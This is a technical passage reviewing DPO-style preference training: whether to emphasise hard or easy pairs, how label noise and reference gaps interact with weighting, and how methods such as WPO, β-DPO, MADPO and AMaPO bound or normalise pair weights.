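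In weighted training, one can test whether the weights caused a spike by recomputing the batch's gradient with every weight set to one and the parameters unchanged. If the norm returns to its usual range, the weights caused the spike. If it stays high, the spike comes from the margin gradients, their alignment or another loss term.

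## When emphasis on hard pairs helps and when it harms

Even when the gradient norm stays steady, extra weight on hard pairs helps only if the model learns something useful from them. A pair may have a low p because the model has not yet learned a real distinction, but also because the label is wrong, the two responses are nearly identical, or the task is beyond the model. p alone does not show which of these is the cause.

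Most of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers keep some pairs and drop the rest, an extreme form of weighting in which every weight is one or zero.

### Easy pairs carry little signal

A pair at p = 0.99 has a coefficient of 0.01, so 50 such pairs have the same total weight in the gradient as one pair at p = 0.5. Each still takes as much compute as any other pair of the same length. This is a good reason to skip easy pairs but a weaker reason to add a focal factor, because plain DPO already gives easy pairs very little weight.

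Qi and colleagues tested this kind of skipping on four preference datasets. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins under a separate model and trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 on them with DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Number of pairs | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 385,000 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
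| Skywork | 77,000 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the hardest tenth of pairs scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on a random tenth on all four datasets. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so no single dataset's result is convincing, but the consistent direction is some evidence for hard pairs. The comparison with the full data is weaker evidence about difficulty, because a random tenth averaged 18.1 across the datasets and the full data averaged 18.3. These models needed few pairs, however Qi and colleagues chose them.

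Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the same subsets and scored them on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better response. Models trained on the hardest tenth scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than those trained on a random tenth, but lower than those trained on the full data for three of the four datasets.

Qi and colleagues' test of different shares suggests that the very hardest pairs are less useful. On SHP, the reward model scored 62.8 when they kept the hardest 5%, 70.6 at 10% and 71.1 at 15%. The low score at 5% is probably not due to a shortage of data, because 5% is still about 19,000 pairs, and on UltraFeedback about 6,100 pairs were enough for a score of 73.3. Because they sort by signed margin, the hardest 5% contains the most badly misranked pairs, and many of these may have wrong labels. They do not report results for a random 5%, which would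 be a useful comparison.

Prioritising confident errors, as SAGE does, also beat random selection on mathematics data in which each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution.

### Wrong labels gain influence during training

Mislabelled pairs tend to become hard pairs as the model learns the general pattern in its data.

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and the model has reached p = 0.9 on the correctly labelled pairs and p = 0.1 on the mislabelled ones. The next table shows the mislabelled pairs' share of the total pair coefficient, with all factors detached.

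| Factor | Share of the total coefficient from wrong labels |
|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 50% |
| (1 − p)^γ, γ = 1 | 90% |
| (1 − p)^γ, γ = 2 | 99% |
| p^γ, γ = 0.05 | 47% |
| p^γ, γ = 1 | 10% |

In plain DPO, a tenth of the data already has half of the influence on training. Adding a factor that emphasises hard pairs, with γ = 2, gives that tenth nearly all of the influence.

If the hard pairs instead have correct labels, the same concentration focuses training on what the model still gets wrong. The value of a hard factor therefore depends on the fraction of hard pairs that are mislabelled. As a rough guide, if that fraction is e and all the pairs push with equal strength on a shared feature, the net push in the right direction is proportional to (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e. This is positive when fewer than half of the hard pairs are mislabelled, but at e = 0.4 it is only a fifth of what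 clean labels would give.

### The reference policy's starting gap

One of the main findings against emphasising hard pairs concerns a different kind of misranking. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a pair misranked when the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Unlike the DPO margin, this ranking does not depend on the reference policy.

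Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on a dataset of human preferences about dialogues, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. For Pythia, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. Most of the fall in loss came from pairs the model already ranked correctly.

The cause is the gap between the two responses under the reference policy. Let

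c = log π_ref(y⁻ | x) − log π_ref(y⁺ | x)

so that c is positive when the reference policy prefers the rejected response. The policy's own log-probability for the chosen response exceeds that for the rejected one by Δ − c. Training therefore corrects the raw ranking only when Δ exceeds c, which means a margin above βc and a loss below −log σ(βc). The table shows what this requires at β = 0.1.

| Starting gap c | Margin needed | Loss at that point | Pair coefficient at that point |
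|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

A starting gap of 50 is not extreme. A chosen response of 250 tokens and a rejected one of 200 have that gap if both average a log-probability of −1 per token. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones.

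When annotators disagree, even perfect optimisation may not correct a misranked pair. If 80% of them prefer the chosen response, the optimal log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 is 1.39/0.1, or 13.9. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 50 higher than the chosen one, the pair stays misranked.

Liu and colleagues cite this finding in FocalPO as a reason to give misranked pairs less weight, but the finding does not support that conclusion. A pair with a starting gap of 50 begins at p = 0.5, like every other pair. Halfway to a correct ranking, it has p = 0.92, so DPO treats it as easy and gives it little weight. DPO fails to correct such pairs because their weight falls too early. A hard factor based on p would make the weight fall even sooner. Uni-DPO's performance weight depends on the policy's own ranking, so it stays higher until the ranking improves.

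However, correcting the ranking may do more harm than good. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages the model's ability to generate good text.

### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues provide more direct evidence against hard pairs, as measured by the DPO loss of models that did not train on them. They compared three ways of training four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

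- all the pairs in random order, as in standard DPO
- all the pairs, sorted from easy to hard
- only the easiest pairs, in random order

The easiest pairs made up 50% of UltraFeedback and 60% of Argilla-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset. Every model did better when trained on easy pairs, and performance fell once the sorted runs reached the hard ones. Sorting the easy pairs made little difference, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for standard DPO and reused it for the other two schemes, which makes the comparison more convincing.

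Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, in order of difficulty.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 raw win rate | AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 28.9 | 27.1 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 15.5 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 25.3 | 24.9 | 24.1 |

Gao and colleagues summarise the gain as 9 to 16%, meaning percentage points of raw win rate. The length-controlled gains are smaller, at 6.7 and 12.0 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses. They took the DPO scores from an earlier paper but tuned the learning rate for Selective DPO themselves, so tuning may account for part of the gain in this table.

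Leaving out hard pairs can also weaken some of the model's skills. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral scored 40.7 before preference training, 30.4 after DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the last score to 28.6. Gao and colleagues note that mathematics questions are common among the hard pairs, and that the model often gave correct answers in the wrong format. The other three models also scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower on GSM8K after Selective DPO than after DPO.

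### The threshold depends on the model

Gao and colleagues argue that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity, so a larger model should be able to use more of them. They tested this on Argilla-7k with three sizes of Qwen2.5. For each size, they trained on pairs sorted from easy to hard and fitted a parabola to the win rates from ten runs. The best share of the data was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion.

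These figures support a link with model size, but three sizes from one model family are too few to establish a general rule. The link may exist because larger models are less affected by wrong labels, rather than because they can learn from pairs that small models cannot.

The difficulty ranking partly transfers between models. Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model still benefited when a 3-billion-parameter model ranked its data, but somewhat less than when they used its own ranking.

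### How much of the harm comes from wrong labels?

Gao and colleagues ran several tests to check whether label noise or poor training settings could explain the harm. They ran the first three on Mistral with Argilla-7k and the last two on Mistral and Llama with UltraFeedback.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverse the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs | The drop in performance remains |
| Mix randomly chosen pairs into each sorted batch | The drop remains |
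| Raise or lower the learning rate | The drop remains and does not come later |
| Reverse labels that a reward model disagrees with | Length-controlled win rate rises by 0.3 and 0.9 points |
| Assume every label is correct with probability 0.6 | Length-controlled win rate changes by +0.1 and −0.5 points |

Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs would help only if most of those labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, the reversal would correct those and make the other 70% wrong. The result therefore does not rule out that a substantial minority of the labels are wrong. Assuming the same error rate for every pair is also a weak test, because it does not identify which pairs are mislabelled.

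The reward-model test is more informative because it reverses individual labels. The gains were small, which suggests that the errors this reward model can detect explain little of the harm, but the model may miss other errors.

Gao and colleagues also inspected examples from Argilla-7k. Near the point where performance started to fall, the labels looked correct but the tasks needed particular skills, such as adding very large numbers or translating from Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest examples as "likely mislabeled", or as involving unusual styles or complex concepts. One prompt asked only for punctuation, which the rejected response supplied, while the chosen response went on to describe the Pacific coast at length.

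The three examples shown at each level are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that both explanations are partly right, with limited ability mattering near the threshold and wrong labels being more common at the extreme.

### Hard prompts in self-play

Difficulty can also be measured for each prompt rather than each pair. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied self-play, in which a model generates the responses for its own preference training. They sampled ten responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model, and treated prompts with a low average score as hard. For the training pairs, they sampled five responses per prompt and used the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.

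The table compares training on the hardest quarter of prompts with training on an equal number drawn at random from the rest. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column is an average of three runs.

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

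Hard prompts improved all three models, but less than easier prompts did. The difference almost disappeared for Llama. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Llama's greater capacity, but Tulu 3 8B is built on a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. If capacity is the explanation, it must include what a model has already learned as well as its number of parameters.

Xiao and colleagues found that training on only the easiest 30% of prompts, instead of all of them, raised Tulu's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.4% to 38.9% and Mistral's from 29.2% to 31.4%. However, they compared different shares of prompts on the same benchmark, and 30% gave Tulu its best result there. On Arena-Hard, the gains were only 1.3 points for Tulu and 1.9 for Mistral.

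Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the hard prompts more useful by finding better chosen responses. Picking the best of 20 samples instead of 5 did not help Tulu. Taking the chosen responses from the much larger Llama 3 70B left the win rate at 34.4 in one setting and reduced it to 26.1 in another. They conclude that poor chosen responses are not the problem. The test with Llama 3 70B is less clear, because it also replaced Tulu's own responses with another model's.

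Average reward is an imperfect measure of prompt difficulty. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so its training does not determine how scores compare across prompts. Xiao and colleagues checked the measure on 800 prompts, and GPT-4o's difficulty ratings put more than 85% of them in the same quarter as average reward did. Even so, a hard prompt can produce an easy pair if the best of its five responses is clearly better than the worst.

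### Near-synonymous responses

Some pairs stay hard because there is almost nothing to distinguish the two responses. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) assume that for some pairs of different responses, such as near-synonyms, every model in the class being trained gives both almost the same score. They prove that a low loss then gives no general guarantee of a correct ranking.

Suppose the model can produce a log-ratio gap of at most 1 in either direction for a particular pair. At β = 0.1, the loss at the maximum gap is 0.644 if the model ranks the pair correctly and 0.744 if it ranks it incorrectly. A model that learns nothing has a loss of 0.693, which is already close to the lowest possible for this pair. If the model could not separate a quarter of the pairs in a dataset at all but learned the rest perfectly, its average loss would level off at about 0.17.

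The proof uses an extreme case in which the dataset consists of one such pair. It shows that no guarantee can hold for every dataset, but not that DPO usually fails on real ones.

Near-synonyms are a problem for hard-example weighting because they never become easy. In this example, p cannot exceed 0.525, so the pair coefficient never falls below 0.475. In plain DPO, that is about 5 times the coefficient of a pair at p = 0.9. With a detached hard factor at γ = 2, the ratio rises to about 107. If the developer rescales the weights to average one, the extra weight on near-synonyms also reduces the weight on pairs that the model could still learn.

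Mohri and Zhong propose Structure-Aware DPO, which requires a smaller margin when two responses have similar meanings and a larger one when they differ. They report that it outperformed DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback and Argilla-7k, with a head-to-head win rate of 58.5%. This supports treating pairs with similar meanings separately from other hard pairs, though the overall win rate does not show how much of the gain comes from those pairs.

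### Separating difficulty from label noise

Human preference labels are usually noisier when the reward gap between the two responses is small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose the worse response 38% of the time when the gap is 0.5, but only 5% of the time when it is 3. Small-gap pairs may therefore appear unhelpful in a study because their labels are noisy.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues try to isolate difficulty by assuming access to an oracle reward model, whose scores they treat as the truth. They define easy pairs as those with a large reward gap, and compare easy and hard pairs in reward model training, DPO and GRPO.

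Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially for smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or exceeded training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. The advantage remained when Wibisono and colleagues added noise to the reward estimates, which matters because real reward models are imperfect.

If the oracle also determines the labels, this is good evidence that small-gap pairs are less useful even when no label is wrong. But using an oracle does not by itself separate the effect of the reward gap from the effect of response quality. Suppose the rewards of the two responses are independent and normally distributed. The chosen response is then on average 1.24 standard deviations better than a typical response in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but only 0.09 standard deviations better in the fifth with the smallest gaps.

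Easy pairs may therefore help partly because their chosen responses are better examples. Xiao and colleagues' failed attempts to improve chosen responses count against this explanation, at least for hard prompts in self-play. A direct test would compare pairs with equally good chosen responses but different reward gaps.

### Which conflicts remain

| Study | What counts as hard | Data | Models | Finding |
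|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Policy gives the rejected response a higher probability | Human dialogue preferences | GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 2 7B | DPO rarely corrects these pairs |
| Gao and colleagues | High DPO loss under models that did not train on the pair | UltraFeedback, Argilla-7k | Four models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Dropping the hardest 40 to 50% helps |
| Xiao and colleagues | Low average reward for responses to the prompt | Models' own responses to UltraFeedback prompts | Tulu 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard prompts help less, except for Llama |
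| Qi and colleagues | Small or negative margin under a separate model | SHP, Skywork, UltraFeedback, RLHFlow | Tulu 3 8B; 2-billion-parameter reward model | The hardest 10% beats a random 10% |
| Mohri and Zhong | Responses with similar meanings | UltraFeedback, Argilla-7k | Neural networks in general, for the proof | A smaller required margin suits these pairs |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Small reward gap under an oracle | Pairs scored by the oracle | Base models of different sizes | Easier pairs work better |

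Several of the apparent conflicts come from different definitions of difficulty. Wibisono and colleagues favour pairs with large reward gaps, while Qi and colleagues favour pairs with small margins. A pair meets both criteria if one response is clearly better but the model has not yet learned to prefer it. Uni-DPO gives its largest weights to such pairs. They are probably not rare, since Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between margins and reward gaps.

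Chen and colleagues' result also fits either side, because the pairs they call misranked need not have a low p. The self-play results show which prompts to use, but not how to weight the pairs those prompts produce.

The conflict between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues is harder to explain. Both use UltraFeedback and rank pairs by margins from preference-trained models, yet the pairs that Qi and colleagues keep are largely the kind that Gao and colleagues discard. The choice of scoring model probably does not explain this, because Gao and colleagues found similar difficulty rankings across models, and Qi and colleagues' reward-model scores varied by only about one point when they selected pairs with three different model families.

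On UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues have the stronger evidence. They report length-controlled gains of 6.7 and 12.0 points over training on all the pairs. Qi and colleagues find that training on the hardest tenth only matches training on the full data, and beats training on a random tenth by 0.9 points.

Qi and colleagues compare their method with one they call SDPO, which they attribute to Gao and colleagues. But they describe SDPO as selecting pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which makes it a different method from Selective DPO, and they keep only 10% of the data. After DPO training, SDPO's length-controlled win rate was no higher than random selection's on any of the four datasets, but reward models trained on its pairs scored higher on all four. Gao and colleagues found that keeping too small a share of easy pairs hurt performance, so a test at 10% is weak evidence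 about Selective DPO.

The amount of training may explain some of the remaining disagreement. With batches of 128, a tenth of UltraFeedback provides only about 48 updates. The coefficients on hard pairs stay high, and these pairs may move the model further in so few steps. Over a full epoch, the model has more time to fit the errors in them. Neither group tested this explanation.

An experiment could settle the question by ranking the pairs in one dataset by a single measure of difficulty and training the same model separately on each fifth, with the same number of updates and a learning rate tuned for each. Researchers could then carefully relabel the hardest fifth. If correcting the labels made those pairs useful, label noise would have been the problem. If not, limited model capacity or nearly identical responses within pairs would be more likely causes.

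## Bounding and normalising the pair weights

A weighting scheme needs limits whichever pairs it favours, because a few extreme weights can dominate a batch's gradient. Developers control the weights by detaching, capping, rescaling or standardising them. None of these operations limits the margin gradient, the vector that a pair's weight multiplies, so a very long pair can still cause a gradient spike.

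### What each operation limits

Detaching a weight (treating it as a constant in the gradient) stops the model from lowering its loss by shrinking the weight instead of ranking the pair better, but it does not limit the weight's size.

Capping replaces any weight above a chosen value C with C. Since 1 − p is below 1, the pair coefficient then stays below C, provided the weight is detached. A cap does not limit how many pairs reach it, or what share of the batch's total weight they make up if the other weights are tiny.

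Rescaling the weights to average 1 does not limit the largest weight, which reached 36 in the earlier batch of 63 easy pairs and one hard pair. Capping the rescaled weights at 5 would raise the effective sample size from about 3 to 29 and reduce the gradient norm from 27 times that of plain DPO to about 4 times. Capping at 5 before rescaling would have no effect because the raw focal factors are all below 1.

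Standardising subtracts the batch mean from each score and divides by the batch's standard deviation. In a batch of 64, no score can then be more than about 7.9 standard deviations from the mean. However, about half the standardised scores are usually negative, so they cannot serve directly as weights. Taking the exponential makes them positive, but a single weight can then reach e^7.9, or about 2,700. Standardising also magnifies trivial differences, so margins that differ by 0.001 end up as widely spread as margins that differ by 10.

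### WPO: detached weights from the policy's likelihood

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, weight pairs by how likely the current policy is to generate them. Preference datasets often contain responses from other models, and the method, weighted preference optimisation, favours responses that resemble the policy's own. In its simplest form, the weight of a response is

w(y) = exp[log π(y | x)/|y|]

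which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The loss for a pair is w(y⁺) · w(y⁻) times the DPO loss. Dividing by length is essential, because the raw probabilities of two responses with log-probabilities of −200 would multiply to e^(−400).

Zhou and colleagues detach these weights. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by making both responses less probable. At the start of training, with β = 0.01 and responses of 200 tokens, the DPO loss pushes the chosen log-probability up with a coefficient of 0.005. The gradient through the weight would push it down with a coefficient of 0.693/200, or about 0.0035, cancelling most of the upward push.

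The simple weight cannot exceed 1, but the default version can. The default divides each token's probability by the sum of squared probabilities over the vocabulary, which is the expected probability of a token sampled from the policy. This keeps the weights of the policy's own responses close to 1 even when the policy is uncertain. But if the most probable token has a probability of 0.1 and the rest is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, its ratio is nearly 10. Dividing by the highest token probability instead would keep the weight from exceeding 1, but it performed worse in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

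Swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves the product of the two weights unchanged, so this weighting does not shift the optimum when labels are noisy. Over five random seeds, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6 with DPO to 24.4 for Mistral 7B, and from 28.2 to 33.8 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with standard deviations of at most 1.4 points. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports a consistent improvement over DPO, but argues that the weights do not correctly adjust for the difference between the policy's responses and the dataset's.

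Limiting a pair's influence on one step does not limit how far the policy can move over many steps. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech model to prefer real recordings to its own output. Before this training, a speech recogniser got 3.9% of the words wrong. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the error rate after training from 4.6% to 29.8% with DPO and from 4.8% to 25.6% with WPO. The rate stayed between 3.7% and 3.8% with two objectives that act on the chosen and rejected responses separately, one of which was the noise-contrastive alignment used in SAGE. The weights clearly offered little protection in this experiment, though it covered only one model and one type of data.

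### β-DPO: one β for each batch

Changing β also changes a pair's influence, since β both multiplies the gradient and sets how quickly the coefficient falls. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) adjust β during training in *β-DPO*. They observed that the best value depends on the data. On human-labelled dialogues, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with weaker ones from a small model, a larger β helped.

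Their rule for each batch is

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α(m̄ − m₀)]

Here β₀ is the usual DPO constant, m̄ is the batch's average margin calculated with β₀, and m₀ is a moving average of m̄ over earlier batches. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly β responds. β is larger for easy batches and smaller for hard ones.

The formula has no lower limit. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and m₀ = 1.5, a batch with an average margin of −1 gets

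β_batch = 0.1 · [1 + 0.5 · (−1 − 1.5)] = −0.025

With a negative β, the loss falls as the log-ratio gap falls, so the step trains the model to prefer the rejected responses. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, criticises β-DPO for this and says it can happen when the average margin is negative. β is negative exactly when the average margin m̄ is more than 1/α below m₀. A batch with an average margin of +0.5 also gets a negative β if m₀ is 3, whereas a slightly negative average leaves β positive if m₀ is near zero.

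Averaging over a batch makes a negative β much less likely. Suppose the margins of individual pairs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. At α = 0.5, a pair-level version of the rule would give a negative β to every pair more than one standard deviation below m₀, about 16% of them. The average of 64 randomly chosen pairs has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so it would have to fall eight standard deviations below m₀ before β became negative. Sorting the data by difficulty would remove this protection. A small positive floor on β would prevent the reversal in every case.

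Wu and colleagues found that pair-level adjustment performs worse. They mixed the human-labelled pairs with varying shares of the pairs that had weaker rejected responses, then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen one.

| Share of pairs with weak rejected responses | DPO | β set per pair | β set per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2 | 49.2 | 57.7 |
| 40% | 29.2 | 16.8 | 34.9 |

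They attribute the collapse at 40% to outliers that receive extreme values of β. Negative values may have contributed, since the pair-level rule can easily produce them.

Wu and colleagues also filter each batch, keeping 80% of the pairs. They draw these at random, with probabilities that follow a normal curve centred on m₀. A pair three standard deviations from m₀ has about 1% of the selection weight of a pair at the centre, so the filter tends to remove very easy and badly misranked pairs. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 51.5 with DPO, 53.4 with filtering alone, 55.2 with the changing β alone and 57.1 with both. For the 410-million-parameter model, filtering contributed more than the changing β.

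They describe a smaller β as allowing more assertive updates on hard data, but its immediate effect is to make those updates smaller. For a log-ratio gap of −5, the gradient coefficient β(1 − p) is 0.062 at β = 0.1 and 0.013 at β = 0.025. A lower β lets the policy move further from the reference only if training continues at that β for long enough. Lowering β for single batches mainly reduces the influence of the hard ones.

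### MADPO's weight

MADPO, the method that Rho proposed in 2025 and revised in 2026, gives each pair its own weight but leaves β fixed. Rho first trains a reward model on the preference data, then uses its scores to calculate a reward gap h for every pair, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The weight on the pair's DPO loss is

w(h) = σ(c · h)/σ(h) if h > −τ, and w(h) = 1 if h ≤ −τ

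The coefficient c depends on the size of the gap:

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / [1 + K · exp(λ(|h| − τ))], with K = (c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min)

The weight is close to c_max when the gap is small, equals 1 when |h| = τ, and approaches c_min when the gap is large. The constant λ sets how abruptly it changes. Since h comes from a reward model that is already trained, each pair's weight stays constant throughout training and doesn't need to be detached from the gradient.

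The ratio rescales the reward gap h, which is easiest to see when the same comparison appears many times with conflicting labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a fraction σ(h) of annotators choose the better response. Multiplying by the weight turns that fraction into σ(c · h), as if the gap were c times as large. A gap of 1 means 73% agreement, but with c = 4 the weighted data look like 98% agreement. MADPO is therefore meant to exaggerate small gaps and understate large ones.

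For a large negative h, the ratio explodes. When z is very negative, σ(z) is approximately e^z, so the ratio becomes

e^(c_min · h)/e^h = e^((c_min − 1)h)

Both c_min − 1 and h are negative, so the exponent is positive and grows as h becomes more negative. At c_min = 0.5 and h = −20, the weight is e^10, or about 22,000. The cap avoids this by setting the weight to 1 whenever h is at or below −τ.

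The table shows the weight at several gaps, with c_max = 4 and τ = 7 from one of Rho's experiments, and c_min = 0.5 and λ = 1 chosen for illustration.

| Reward gap h | c | Weight without the cap | Weight with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.53 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| +1 | 3.95 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| −1 | 3.95 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| −4 | 3.19 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| −10 | 0.53 | 111 | 1 |
| −20 | 0.50 | 22,000 | 1 |

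MADPO gives very little weight to pairs with a mildly negative gap, where the reward model slightly prefers the rejected response, although Rho describes it as amplifying hard pairs. At a gap of size 1, it raises the weight of labels that agree with the reward model by a third and cuts the weight of labels that disagree by 93%. The disagreeing labels' share of the total weight falls from 27% to 2%. Most of the amplification therefore comes from down-weighting the labels that disagree, which makes MADPO closer to a filter for disputed labels than to a focal factor.

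The filter can catch only the errors that the reward model detects. Rho trains the reward model on the same 97,712 pairs as the policy, so if the reward model has memorised a wrong label, that pair gets a positive gap and a normal weight.

The cap also makes the weights inconsistent. A pair with a gap of −4 has almost no influence, while one with a gap of −10 has the same weight as in plain DPO, even though the reward model gives its label only a 0.005% chance of matching an annotator's choice. A weight of zero would keep the gradient just as stable and discard such labels, but it would also remove the only thing that stops the margin growing on clear comparisons.

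### The cap changes the optimum

Rho states that the optimal margin for every pair is m = c · h. This is correct without the cap, because the weighted labels then have the proportions σ(c · h) and σ(−c · h). It is also correct with the cap when the absolute value of the gap is less than τ, because neither label reaches the cap.

When the gap is larger, the cap changes the weight on the minority label. Writing h for the gap when the better response is labelled chosen, the two pushes balance where

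σ(c · h) · (1 − p) = σ(−h) · p

which gives m = h + log w(h). For positive h, the weight is never below 0.5, because σ(c · h) is at least 0.5 and σ(h) is at most 1. The cap therefore prevents MADPO from reducing the optimal margin by more than log 2, or 0.69, however small c_min is.

For a gap of 10 with the settings above, the optimal margin is 5.3 under Rho's formula but 9.995 with the cap, so the cap removes almost all the regularisation of easy pairs. Rho's proof of the formula uses the uncapped ratio for both labels. A separate proof in the same appendix uses the capped weight but shows only that the optimal margin rises with c, not that c has much effect.

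The calculation also shows why the uncapped weight was so large. The weighting reduces the margin on easy comparisons by giving very large weights to the rare labels that contradict them. Any cap low enough to prevent the resulting spikes also removes most of this regularisation.

### MADPO's stress test and ablation

To test the cap, Rho flipped the labels on 30% of the training pairs, all of which had reward gaps above τ, so that their gaps fell below −τ. He then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on this data without gradient clipping. The gradient norm spiked by orders of magnitude without the cap, but closely followed plain DPO's with it.

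This is convincing evidence that unbounded weights cause spikes and that the cap stops them. The match with plain DPO is expected because the capped weight on every inverted pair is 1. For the same reason, the cap protects no better than plain DPO against learning the inverted labels. The test measured gradient norms, not the quality of the resulting summaries.

On the original data, which consist of Reddit posts and their summaries, a judge model compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts. Rho reports the net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, and counts a win only if the judge makes the same choice with the summaries in both orders. Across five sampling temperatures, the results against the untrained model were:

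| Version | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 42.0 to 44.9 |
| Regularisation of large gaps only | 48.3 to 52.4 |
| Amplification of small gaps only | 80.0 to 83.0 |

Amplification accounts for most of the gain, as the analysis of the cap would suggest. Against the amplification-only version, the full method had a net win rate of 5.2 points at temperature zero and was roughly level at the other temperatures. A net win rate on 1,000 posts can have a standard error of up to 3.2 points, so this is weak evidence that the regularisation adds anything. The regularisation's effect depends heavily on c_min. With τ = 7 and c_min = 0.5, the weights for all large gaps are within 1% of 1, while at c_min = 0 some approach 0.5.

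The large lead over DPO could partly reflect a weaker pull towards the reference policy. For small gaps, the optimal log-ratio gap is c · h/β, the same as plain DPO would reach with β/c. Rho tuned β for DPO over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but a coefficient of 4 at β = 0.01 corresponds to β = 0.0025 in plain DPO, below the lowest value he tried. In a separate test at β = 0.1, the net win rate rose from 39.0 at c_max = 2 to 58.7 at c_max = 6. A falling effective β could also produce this rise. Testing DPO at lower β would help separate this effect from that of filtering disputed labels.

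MADPO also beat β-DPO at every temperature, with net win rates between 2.2 and 11.3.

### AMaPO: a standardised offset inside the sigmoid

In AMaPO, Deng and colleagues avoid large weights by adjusting the margin instead of multiplying the loss. They use the length-normalised ranking u from Uni-DPO's performance weight and subtract an offset g:

L = −log σ(u − g)

The offset depends on the batch mean μ and standard deviation s of u. For each pair, they calculate

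k = max(μ · (μ − u)/s, 0)

and set g = 0 if k is zero and g = β · e^k otherwise. They detach the offset, so the model cannot reduce it directly.

The pair coefficient is σ(g − u), which cannot exceed 1 however large the exponential makes the offset. If e^k multiplied the loss instead, a pair with k = 5 would have about 148 times the weight of a pair with k = 0.

The drawback of the bound is an abrupt change at the batch mean. The table uses β = 3, roughly the best value in Deng and colleagues' tests, and sets both μ and s to 1 for illustration.

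| u | Offset g | Coefficient without the offset | Coefficient with the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| −1.0 | 22.2 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The coefficient nearly quadruples when u moves from just above the mean to just below it. The pair at u = 0.9 is also correctly ranked, since u is positive. Deng and colleagues want to suppress gradients on correctly ranked pairs, but their rule gives larger coefficients to pairs below the batch average. Even if the policy ranks every pair in a batch correctly, some will be below average and get nearly the maximum coefficient.

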